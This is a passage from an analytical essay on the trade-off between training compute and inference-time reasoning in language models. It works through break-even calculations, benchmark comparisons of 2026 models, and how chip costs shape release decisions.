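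It is less certain how far a developer can go in replacing parameters with extra data. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones were still improving at the highest ratios tested, up to 1,000. But they improved more slowly than the Chinchilla formula predicts when it is fitted only to models trained on ordinary amounts of data, so a developer relying on that formula would overestimate the benefit of extra data. Others have proposed a minimum size, around 30 per cent of the Chinchilla-optimal one, below which no amount of data makes up for the missing parameters. Sardana and colleagues saw no sign of it, though their largest model was tiny by current standards. The supply of text is another limit. *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* notes that compute grows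 much faster than the web text available for training, and that simply repeating the same text, the usual remedy, eventually makes models worse.

Overtraining has nevertheless become normal practice. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the size of published models with the Chinchilla-optimal size for their training compute, and finds that the ratio falls by 42 per cent a year, halving about every 15 months. Models can still grow in absolute terms, because the Chinchilla-optimal size rises with the square root of training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If both trends applied to the same models, active parameters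 would increase by 15 to 30 per cent a year. Part of the measured decline in the ratio may come from the switch to mixture-of-experts models, since Ruiloba Portilla compares their active parameters with an optimum that DeepMind derived for models that use all their parameters.

### How many tokens replace a larger training run

Overtraining uses more compute in training to save compute at inference. Longer reasoning does the reverse, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much more inference compute a model needs to make up for a given reduction in training compute.

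Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, made the estimates that most later work refers to. They looked at several techniques and asked how far each could shift compute from one side to the other without changing performance. Converted from powers of ten into multiples, their largest shifts were:

| Technique | Training compute changes by up to | Inference compute changes in the other direction by up to |
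|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16 times | 5 times |
| Pruning (removing parameters that matter little) | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Searching through possible moves, in games | 40 times | 40 times |
| Many attempts, answers expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that a technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten if the other increases by somewhat more than that. The last row is the exception because a computer can test each answer using almost no compute, as when a program has to pass automatic tests, so a weak model can keep trying until it succeeds. They gave no figure for chain of thought, the technique that grew into today's reasoning tokens. Forethought drew on their work and an earlier study of board games to suggest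 that ten times the inference compute is often worth between three and ten times the pre-training compute.

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla estimated how many tokens reasoning models trained with different amounts of compute need to reach the same score. The work was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Ruiloba Portilla matched Artificial Analysis' test results, which record how many tokens each model generated, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla then grouped the results into bands by training compute and tokens, averaged the ten best scores in each combination, and drew a line for each level of training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the line for models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reaches 70 per cent at 111,300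 tokens, and the line for 10²⁴ FLOP reaches it at 1.6 million. These totals cover a run of the whole test. If each run included each of the 198 questions once, the models trained with more compute used about 560 tokens per question and those trained with less used about 8,100.

Ruiloba Portilla summarises this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, which would be 25 times as many tokens. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. According to the post's appendix, the 1.4 comes from the same two crossing points, so the figures should agree. I found no published explanation for the difference, so the calculations below use a range of 14 to 25.

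The range also understates the real uncertainty because it comes from one test at one score. On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that a similar step in training compute was equivalent to about ten times the tokens. The bands mix models from different companies and years, so a model with more training compute may also have had better data or a better training method. For closed models, the training compute is an estimate, and Ruiloba Portilla says its error bars are wide enough to change the result.

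Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens and calls the result consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson, who counted compute. But a model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer parameters, so it uses less compute per token. If it has about a third as many parameters, generating 14 to 25 times the tokens takes only 4.6 to 8 times the inference compute, a better rate than the 2023 rule of thumb.

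### Working out the break-even

Suppose a developer is deciding between a large model and one that uses a tenth of the training compute but reasons for longer. Call the large model's training compute C and its lifetime inference compute I.

1. The smaller model saves 0.9 × C on training.
2. If the developer cuts parameters and training data in the same proportion, each falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.
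3. Each task takes 14 to 25 times as many tokens, and each token takes 3.2 times less arithmetic, so each task takes about 4.6 to 8 times the arithmetic.
4. The extra inference over the model's life is therefore between 3.6 × I and 6.9 × I.
5. The smaller model is cheaper overall only if that is less than 0.9 × C, which means I has to be below roughly 13 to 25 per cent of C.

Since I ÷ C equals T ÷ 3D, we can also state the limit in tokens. A large model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches the limit after serving 3.9 to 7.6 trillion tokens. At Altman's old figure of 100 billion tokens a day, that takes 39 to 76 days.

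Large developers are well past this point with their most popular models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. If 2025 was similar, OpenAI's inference compute was more than 200 per cent of the compute for all its final training runs combined, far above the limit of 13 to 25 per cent. For models used this heavily, putting more compute into training is cheaper than lengthening the reasoning for every request.

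The calculation depends heavily on step 2. Developers can save training compute by cutting parameters, data or both, and the effect on each task is very different:

| Active parameters of the smaller model | Arithmetic per task, compared with the large model | Smaller model is cheaper if the large model's lifetime inference is below |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 14 to 25 times | 4 to 7% of its training compute |
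| √10 times fewer | 4.6 to 8 times | 13 to 25% |
| 10 times fewer | 1.4 to 2.5 times | 60 to 205% |

The first row is plausible. Of OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b has only 1.4 times as many active parameters as gpt-oss-20b (5.1 billion versus 3.6 billion), but Epoch AI estimates that it took nine times as much training compute.

The break-even also assumes that T consists of output. A model that reasons for longer produces more output tokens but doesn't need more input. In the Kimi K2.6 example, each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the smaller model's cost per task is only about 1.9 to 3.3 times the large model's, which raises the limit to between 40 and 95 per cent of the training cost. For requests made up mostly of output, the limit stays at 13 to 25 per cent, whether measured in money or in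 arithmetic, but in money the large model reaches it three to five times sooner because decode is less efficient than training.

Not every request needs the full capability. Suppose the smaller model handles ordinary requests well with no more tokens than the large one would use, but needs 14 to 25 times as many for hard ones. Ordinary requests then cost a third as much as on the large model, so the smaller model is cheaper overall, at any volume, if hard requests make up less than about 9 to 16 per cent of the total. This saving is presumably much of the appeal of effort settings, and of systems like OpenAI's GPT-5, which *Exstill* (2026) describes as sending each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons more.

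A developer can also choose a size other than these two. Epoch AI shows that if β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the cheapest design uses α ÷ (α + β) of its total compute for training. In its example, a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. Converted to compute, Ruiloba Portilla's figures imply an α between 0.66 and 0.9 when β is 1, so the cheapest design would use 1.1 to 1.5 times as much compute for inference as for training. If the large model's lifetime inference came to half its training compute, cutting training tenfold would cost more overall, but a smaller cut would save money.

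Developers have to forecast demand before training starts, and overestimating it is the more expensive mistake if they choose a large model. They bear the full training cost even if few customers use the model, whereas with longer reasoning they pay only for the tokens that customers use. The advantage of a large model can also be short-lived. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini took 43 million output tokens to reach about 27 per cent in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 at low effort took about 5 million that December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is 73-fold, but it ranges from 27-fold to 32,000-fold depending on how one treats a single expensive early model, so Epoch AI's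 more cautious figure seems the better guide.

### Plateaus and differences between tasks

Longer reasoning can substitute for a bigger model only up to a point, a limit the break-even calculation leaves out. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says the trade-off works over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond it. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off or fall past a certain number of tokens in every half-year period, and the models that used the most tokens mostly didn't score best. Some of this may be an artefact of pooling different models, because weak models that produce long outputs appear at the high-token end. The number of tokens beyond which scores stop improving has generally risen with newer models, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

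Tests that change the effort setting on a single model avoid the pooling problem, and several have used the gpt-oss models. In *MemoReason* (2026), which tests reasoning about real and invented facts, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the real facts rose from 90.8 per cent at low effort to 94.3 per cent at medium, then fell to 92.7 per cent at high. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that both gpt-oss models did better at high effort than at medium, though both tended to write more tokens on questions they got wrong.

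The benefit of extra tokens also depends on how hard the question is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 puzzles about finding the best explanation for a set of facts. High reasoning effort raised the overall score only from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent, but it raised the score on the third of the puzzles that people found hardest from 53.8 to 69.2 per cent. An average over a whole test can therefore hide most of the gain for a customer with hard problems.

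But a problem can also be too hard for extra tokens to help a small model. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released on the same day, at low and high effort. The 120b model scored higher on every test at every token budget. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the 20b model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model benefited more from longer reasoning on the harder tests. Each of these ratios rests on only four scores, so the pattern is more informative than the exact values. If the larger model gains more from the same increase in tokens, raising the effort on both widens the gap, and there may be no break-even point at which the smaller one catches up.

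Longer reasoning also cannot easily make up for missing knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the 20b model does well on AIME, a mathematics competition, using over 20,000 tokens per problem on average. It lags behind on GPQA, which depends more on knowing facts, because of its size. This makes GPQA an awkward basis for estimating how many reasoning tokens can generally substitute for a larger model. On a test that depended less on stored facts, fewer tokens might be enough.

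A more controlled comparison also favours bigger models. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one large model answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other, and tested them on 18 benchmarks. Models that reasoned usually scored higher than models of the same size that did not. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned scored 55.4, slightly above a 14-billion-parameter model that did not. But at equal compute, bigger models without reasoning did better in most cases, because the reasoning models' outputs were 7 to 15 times as long. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended questions, and mainly in models with at least 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, a bigger model that answered directly was the better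 use of compute.

These models started from pretrained networks and learned to reason by copying another model's answers, so the training costs in the comparison leave out most of what a developer would pay for a bigger model. The study is therefore more useful for comparing inference costs than training costs. *EdgeReasoning* (2025), which tested small models on low-power chips, found that either a bigger model or longer reasoning can give better results. An 8-billion-parameter model that wrote 811 tokens beat a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote 92. In another comparison, the smaller model lost to the larger one writing 374 tokens, which takes about a fifth less arithmetic than writing 811 tokens with the smaller model.

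*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gives a partial theoretical explanation, modelling reasoning as splitting a problem into a series of smaller choices. More steps make each choice easier but add chances to go wrong, so reasoning has a best length, which gets shorter as models become more capable. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong answers came with reasoning one and a half to two times as long as right ones, but when they stopped the model at a set length, the loss in accuracy cancelled out the saving.

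### Waiting time

The lifetime formula counts arithmetic but not how long the customer waits. If a large model solves a problem in 4,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, the customer waits 80 seconds. A smaller model that needs 25 times as many tokens generates 100,000, which takes about 33 minutes at the same speed.

A smaller model can run faster, but not by enough. Under Erdil's rule, the shortest time per token rises with the square root of the parameter count, so a model with 3.2 times fewer parameters can be at most about 1.8 times as fast, which still leaves a wait of 19 minutes. The developer could also generate tokens faster by serving fewer customers at once, but the cost per token then rises steeply, and the growing KV cache already makes the later tokens of a long answer more expensive.

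A half-hour delay hardly matters for an agent working overnight, but it rules out the smaller model for a programmer waiting for a suggestion or a customer on a support line, regardless of cost. Running several shorter attempts in parallel can reduce the delay. Twenty-five attempts of 4,000 tokens use as many output tokens as a single chain of 100,000 and finish in about the time of one attempt, but a person or program then has to pick out the right answer. Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate does not cover this method.

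### Choosing size, data and attempts together

Sardana and colleagues asked which model to train for a given level of demand, and Villalobos and Atkinson mostly studied how to run models that were already trained. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) combined the two questions in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They chose the number of parameters (N), training tokens (D) and attempts per question (k) together, with one compute budget for training (6ND) and another for answering (2Nk per token of the answer). With the answering budget fixed, halving the model's size allows twice as many attempts.

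The researchers fitted their formulas to 106 small models and found that the best design was much smaller, and trained on much more data, than a model built to the Chinchilla ratio. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters, and the inference budget allowed it about two attempts. It succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time. A 37-million-parameter model trained with the same compute could make 27 attempts and succeeded 49.9 per cent of the time. Small, overtrained models did best on all eight tests. They also did best on the three tests for which the researchers trained the models further, although the best amount of overtraining was then somewhat lower.

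In these results, a question counts as solved if any of the attempts is right, which assumes that the right one can be identified perfectly and at no cost. That is nearly true for code with good automatic tests but far from true for legal advice. The millionfold figure in the 2023 estimates depended on the same assumption. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and some of the scores were very low. The best score on one science test was 0.14 per cent. The results point in the same direction as those of Sardana and colleagues, but the recommended sizes are little guide to how large a frontier model should be.

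*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) gives another reason to favour more training. In its simplified mathematical model of learning, more training data improves a single attempt and, up to a point, makes each further attempt more useful, because fewer problems remain nearly impossible. A developer that measured the exchange rate on an existing model and assumed it was fixed would therefore train too little. The gpt-oss results on hard tests look like the same effect, although those models differ in size as well as training compute.

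### Why cheap generation helps with training

Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to prefer a model that takes little compute to run, even before it has any customers. Here, a developer trains the model on its own practice attempts so that successful ones become more likely. Generating R tokens of attempts adds 2NR to the lifetime formula, not counting the compute used to learn from them. A developer planning a lot of reinforcement learning should therefore treat R as additional demand when choosing N.

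With a budget of 10²³ FLOP for generating attempts of 10,000 tokens each, a 70-billion-parameter model can make about 71 million attempts and a 22-billion-parameter model about 226 million, so the smaller model gets feedback on three times as many. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) likewise found in its experiments that, at a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer attempts and fewer parameter updates. Memory also limits the speed of generation during training, as *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a paper on reducing the compute that long reasoning takes in training, points out. Anything that speeds up decoding for customers, such as a smaller cache or better software, therefore also shortens this stage of training.

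How much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends partly on its pretraining, so a developer should not necessarily make the model as small as possible and leave the rest to reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how to divide compute between the two stages using chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. When total compute was small, nearly all of it was best used for pretraining, because a weak model rarely finds the right move and so has little to learn from. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5 to 32 per cent for a 20-million-parameter model. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a billion-parameter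 model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also finds that pretraining should get the largest share of compute, but that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Neither result comes from a frontier model, so it is still unclear how far reinforcement learning's share should rise for those models.

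There is little evidence from frontier developers. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI governance, compared two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times more compute for inference raised the model's AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord concluded that matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects that the charts have no numbers on their compute axes, that the slopes are based on a handful of points, and that better training methods have since more than doubled the slope in some published experiments. Ord's estimate of 10,000 is probably too high for current methods. Even at OpenAI's original rate, which option is cheaper depends on how much the model is used, since a developer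 pays for reinforcement learning once but for longer reasoning on every request.

These findings are fairly consistent with using an overtrained small model. It has seen a lot of data, which made reinforcement learning more productive in the chess experiments, and each of its attempts takes little compute. The main evidence against this choice is that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. Consistent with that, Roberts and colleagues found that the best amount of overtraining is somewhat lower for models that will be trained further.

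## Telling where a new model's gains came from

When a new model scores higher than the last one, an outsider usually can't see why. The network may be larger, the training may be better, or the model may write more reasoning tokens on each question. The cause matters because customers pay for longer reasoning on every request and lose that part of the gain when they turn the reasoning effort down.

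Three comparisons of published test results give a rough division:

1. Compare the old and new models at equal token use. Whatever the new model gains with the old model's number of tokens comes from a better model, which could mean more parameters, better data or better training.
2. Compare the effort settings of the new model. Every setting runs the same parameters, so differences between them come from the length of the reasoning.
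3. Compare the cost per task. Together with the price per token, it shows roughly how much each model's token use has changed, even if nobody has published a count.

Suppose the old model scores A, and the new one scores B while using more tokens. If the new model would score M with only the old model's tokens, then

B − A = (M − A) + (B − M)

M − A is the gain from a better model, and B − M is the gain from longer reasoning. An outsider usually has to estimate M from the new model's lower effort settings.

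### Keeping to one version of the index

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is useful for telling where a new model's gains came from because the company tests many models at every effort setting. But the company often changes the tests. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 66 on September 1, 2026, 53 on September 9 and 49 on version 5.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. In version 5.0, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests, upgraded three and removed three others. It also launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

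Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Cost comparisons need the same care because on July 30, 2026, Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates cost per task, which raised its estimates slightly.

### Fable 5.1 against Fable 5

On the index version in use on September 1, Fable 5 scored 62 at max effort and Fable 5.1 scored 66. Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens, so longer reasoning could explain some of the four-point gain.

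Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 scored 58 with 13.1 million output tokens at the lowest of its five effort settings, and 66 with 143.7 million at the highest. Token use rose 11-fold, or about three and a half doublings, so the score rose by about 2.3 points per doubling on average.

Fable 5 must have used about 85 million tokens (143.7 million ÷ 1.7), about three-quarters of a doubling below Fable 5.1's maximum. With that many tokens, Fable 5.1 would have scored about 64. So about two of the four points came from a better model and the other two from longer reasoning.

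The estimate assumes that each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points. The xhigh setting gives some support for this. It scored 65 and cost 28 per cent less than max. If its token use was lower by the same proportion, it used about 104 million tokens, for which the 2.3-point rule also predicts a score of 65. However, Artificial Analysis rounds these scores to whole points, so the better model could account for one to three of the four points gained.

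Fable 5.1's score also includes answers from an older Opus model, which took over when the safety system flagged a request and produced about 4 per cent of the output tokens. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8 per cent of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch. If Fable 5.1 handed over fewer requests than Fable 5, its score could have risen without any change in the model or its reasoning.

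The choice of tests can also reverse a result. On the same index version, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives OpenAI's model a score of 61 with 42 million tokens. The 2.3-point rule puts Fable 5.1 at about 62 with that many tokens, so the two models were nearly level at equal token use. Fable 5.1's five-point lead at max effort came from generating more tokens. On version 5.0, Astra was clearly better at any comparable number of tokens, scoring 57 with 54.3 million while Fable 5.1 at xhigh scored 50 with 110 million.

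### Working back from the bill

When token counts are missing, the cost per task can stand in for them:

change in token use = change in cost per task ÷ change in price per token

The result weights each type of token by its price, so an output token counts for more than a cached one. The formula works only if the prices of input, output and cached tokens all differ by the same factor between the two models. As a check, Fable 5.1 would have cost $5.16 per task instead of $3.14 at Fable 5's prices. That implies 1.64 times the token use, close to the 1.7 times that Artificial Analysis measured for output.

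Applied to other 2026 releases, all at max effort, the formula gives:

| New model, compared with | Score | Price per token | Cost per task | Implied token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 | 56 → 60 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 0.8 times |
| Opus 5, with Fable 5 | 60 → 61 | 0.5 times | 0.7 times | 1.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 → 53 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 0.6 times |
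| Fable 5.2, with Fable 5.1 | 49 → 65 | 0.8 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |

Fable 5 and Astra scored higher than the older models while using fewer tokens, so their gains must have come from better models. However, each token cost more and may have taken more computation to produce.

Opus 5, by contrast, matched Fable 5 at half the price per token while using about one and a half times as many tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) notes that it still had less factual knowledge than Fable 5, as expected from the models' size classes. This looks like the trade described in the previous section, in which a smaller model reasons for longer.

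On one test, the results for separate effort settings allow a fuller division. AA-Briefcase gives models tasks from office projects that last several weeks. It rates them in Elo points, a scale based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts Fable 5 at 1574 for $22.30 per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives the costs of Opus 5's top three settings:

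| Opus 5 setting | Elo | Cost per task | Token use compared with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1606 | $10.41 | 0.9 times |
| Xhigh | 1693 | $14.26 | 1.3 times |
| Max | 1720 | $17.79 | 1.6 times |

The last column again adjusts for Opus 5's lower prices. At high effort, Opus 5 beat Fable 5 by 32 points with slightly fewer tokens. Raising the effort from high to max added another 114 points. About a fifth of the 146-point gain therefore came from a better model, and the rest from longer reasoning.

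### Fable 5.2: cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

Anthropic cut the price of tokens by 20 per cent with Fable 5.2, but the cost per task rose anyway. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives $26.54 per task. For Fable 5.1, the company lists $4.47 at low effort and a 2.9-fold range across the settings, so the most expensive setting, presumably max, cost about $13. (These figures come from versions 5.0 and 5.0.1 of the index, which use the same nine tests.)

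The score rose by 16 points while token use went up about two and a half times. More tokens alone would probably not have raised Fable 5.1's score that much, since it had already stopped improving between xhigh, where it scored 50, and max, where it scored 49.

Even so, Fable 5.2 might not have gained all 16 points if it had used the same number of tokens as Fable 5.1. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) reports that the model performs well at high effort but is less efficient at medium and low. This suggests that better training made longer reasoning useful again. If so, neither better training nor longer reasoning explains the gain by itself. Separating their effects would require Fable 5.2's score at a setting that uses about as many tokens as Fable 5.1 did.

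Output tokens also capture only part of the work a model does. Across the index, Fable 5.2 wrote about five times as many output tokens as GPT-6 Astra (275 million against 54.3 million) but took in about 17 times as many input tokens (28.3 billion against 1.68 billion). Because agents resend their history at each step, a model that takes many short steps can have a large input bill even if it writes little. A comparison at equal output tokens would miss this, so cost per task is worth checking even when output counts are available.

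### The argument that most gains come from longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord applied the equal-token comparison to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the first reasoning models. Ord assumed that Anthropic built it by applying reinforcement learning to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning mode.

Using data from Epoch AI, Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the logarithm of the number of output tokens. The points lay close to a straight line, and the older model fell slightly below it. The vertical distance from the older model to the line is the gain from reinforcement learning at an equal number of tokens. The rise along the line from there is the gain from longer reasoning.

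| Test | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of competition problems, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers, so each use cost about 30 times as much.

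Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same two models and suggested that about half the gain came from training and half from longer reasoning. They measured the effect of training by turning off the newer model's reasoning. But even with reasoning off, its answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the gain they credited to training came from extra tokens. Ord's method corrects for those extra tokens.

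Ord's straight lines can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. Ord says the conclusion still holds if a curve that levels off replaces the line. If Anthropic started from a better model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of the gains due to reinforcement learning would be even smaller.

### The case against

Ord's figures describe one company's step from a model that did not reason at length to one that did. That first step probably brings the largest gains, so the same shares may not apply when one reasoning model replaces another. Ord calls for comparing successive generations of reasoning models but says this is difficult with public data, because each release also includes improvements unrelated to reinforcement learning.

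The 2026 releases do not follow a single pattern. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol while using fewer tokens. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored four points higher and used 10 to 30 per cent more output tokens. Even if each doubling of tokens added 5 points, about twice Fable 5.1's rate, 30 per cent more tokens would add only about 2. Most of the gain therefore came from a better model. The cost per task also fell by 31 per cent.

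In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If that holds for the index too, longer reasoning can't explain the gain.

Other releases fit Ord's argument better. On AA-Briefcase, nearly four-fifths of Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 came from longer reasoning. In September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came within two points of Opus 5.5, but Sonnet used the most output tokens per task of any model Artificial Analysis had measured.

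A harder problem is that the shares depend on which model is used to measure the benefit of extra tokens. Ord uses the newer model, which had learned to make use of them. Making the older model write 30 times as much would probably have helped it far less, and measured that way, most of the gain would be attributed to training. Ord acknowledges that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning productively.

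Following the newer model's curve makes sense for measuring how much of the gain customers must keep paying for. It is less useful for working out what caused the gain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed both the training and the tokens. The same applies to Fable 5.2. Following Fable 5.1's flat curve would credit almost all 16 points to the better model, even though customers still have to pay for two and a half times as many tokens to get them.

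### What the overall trend shows

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

This is good evidence that progress at the frontier has been faster with reasoning models than without them. It doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of the reinforcement learning that came with it, because the index does not hold token use constant. Reasoning models may also have benefited from steady growth in training compute, which Epoch AI puts at fivefold a year since 2020. Non-reasoning models may have improved more slowly because developers put less effort into them once reasoning models became the main product.

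A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. If progress would have continued at 6 points a year without reasoning models, the other 8 of the 14 points would be the combined effect of the new training and the longer reasoning. If Ord's shares of 63 to 92 per cent applied to those 8 points, longer reasoning would account for 5 to 7 points a year. Even on assumptions favourable to Ord, that is between about a third and a half of the total.

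Index points also do not translate directly into useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### What outsiders cannot work out

Even a careful comparison of models at equal token counts doesn't show what made one better. Raschka points out that you can't tell from a difference in scores which design choice produced it, because training data, later training and tool use affect the result along with the network's design. OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

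Outsiders also can't convert tokens into inference compute, because developers keep active parameter counts secret. Astra writes fewer tokens per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it uses less compute per task if the two models have the same number of active parameters, but more if Astra has three times as many. The 2.5-fold difference in price doesn't show which model uses more, since OpenAI may have changed its profit margin.

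Tests of factual recall give a weak clue to the source of a model's gains, because longer reasoning can't easily supply facts the model doesn't know. On one such test, AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 8 percentage points more of the questions correctly than GPT-6 Sol and was less likely to guess when it didn't know. The gain therefore probably reflects better training or a different underlying model. Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 by only 1.8 points and guessed more often, as one would expect if Anthropic had changed little besides the later stages of training. These results don't show how large any of the models are.

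The token counts come mostly from the developers. Artificial Analysis uses the numbers that each provider reports, and OpenAI does not show customers the reasoning tokens included in its counts.

Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could do this analysis easily, because they can run the model from before reinforcement learning and the finished model with the same token budgets. An overseer who can request information from a developer could ask for both models' scores at each budget, along with their active parameters. This would replace the estimate of M with a measurement and show how much inference compute each gain required.

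## Predicting which models are released, to whom and when

A developer that has trained an expensive model can use it in at least six ways, and can combine them. The cost of running the model affects which ones make sense.

| Outcome | Cost conditions that favour it | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Enough chips for the expected demand, and enough customers to fill large batches | The model appears in every paid plan without special limits |
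| High price | Few customers, whose tasks are worth far more than the tokens | A price several times that of the developer's other models |
| Rationed access | Customers want more at the listed price than the chips can supply | Waiting lists, staged dates, lower limits at busy hours |
| Release after making it cheaper | Running costs are falling fast, so a few months' delay loses little revenue | A preview or a leak, then a general release at a much lower price |
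| Teacher for a smaller model | The smaller model keeps most of the ability at a fraction of the cost per token | A cheap model that comes close to the best one, and measures to stop rivals copying outputs |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff gain more from the chips than customers would pay | Very little, apart from staff remarks, leaks and published results from a model nobody can buy |

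When chips are scarce, even a profitable model can be a poor use of them. The Stratechery business analysis *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that the large cloud companies have to weigh opportunity cost, which is what the same chips would earn in another use. Microsoft, for instance, put its own products ahead of some cloud customers because those products bring higher margins and more revenue over a customer's lifetime.

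An invented example:

- A large model produces 20 million output tokens an hour on one rack and sells for $125 per million, which brings in $2,500.
- A smaller model produces 200 million an hour on the same rack and sells for $25 per million, which brings in $5,000.

Both models bring in enough to cover the $756 an hour that a GB200 rack costs at CoreWeave's list price. But if customers would buy everything the smaller model can produce, each rack running the large model earns the developer $2,500 an hour less than it would running the smaller one. The developer could ration the large model, double its price, or wait until engineers double its output. If the rack would otherwise stand idle, any price above the running cost leaves the developer better off.

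### GPT-4.5: sold to everyone, then withdrawn

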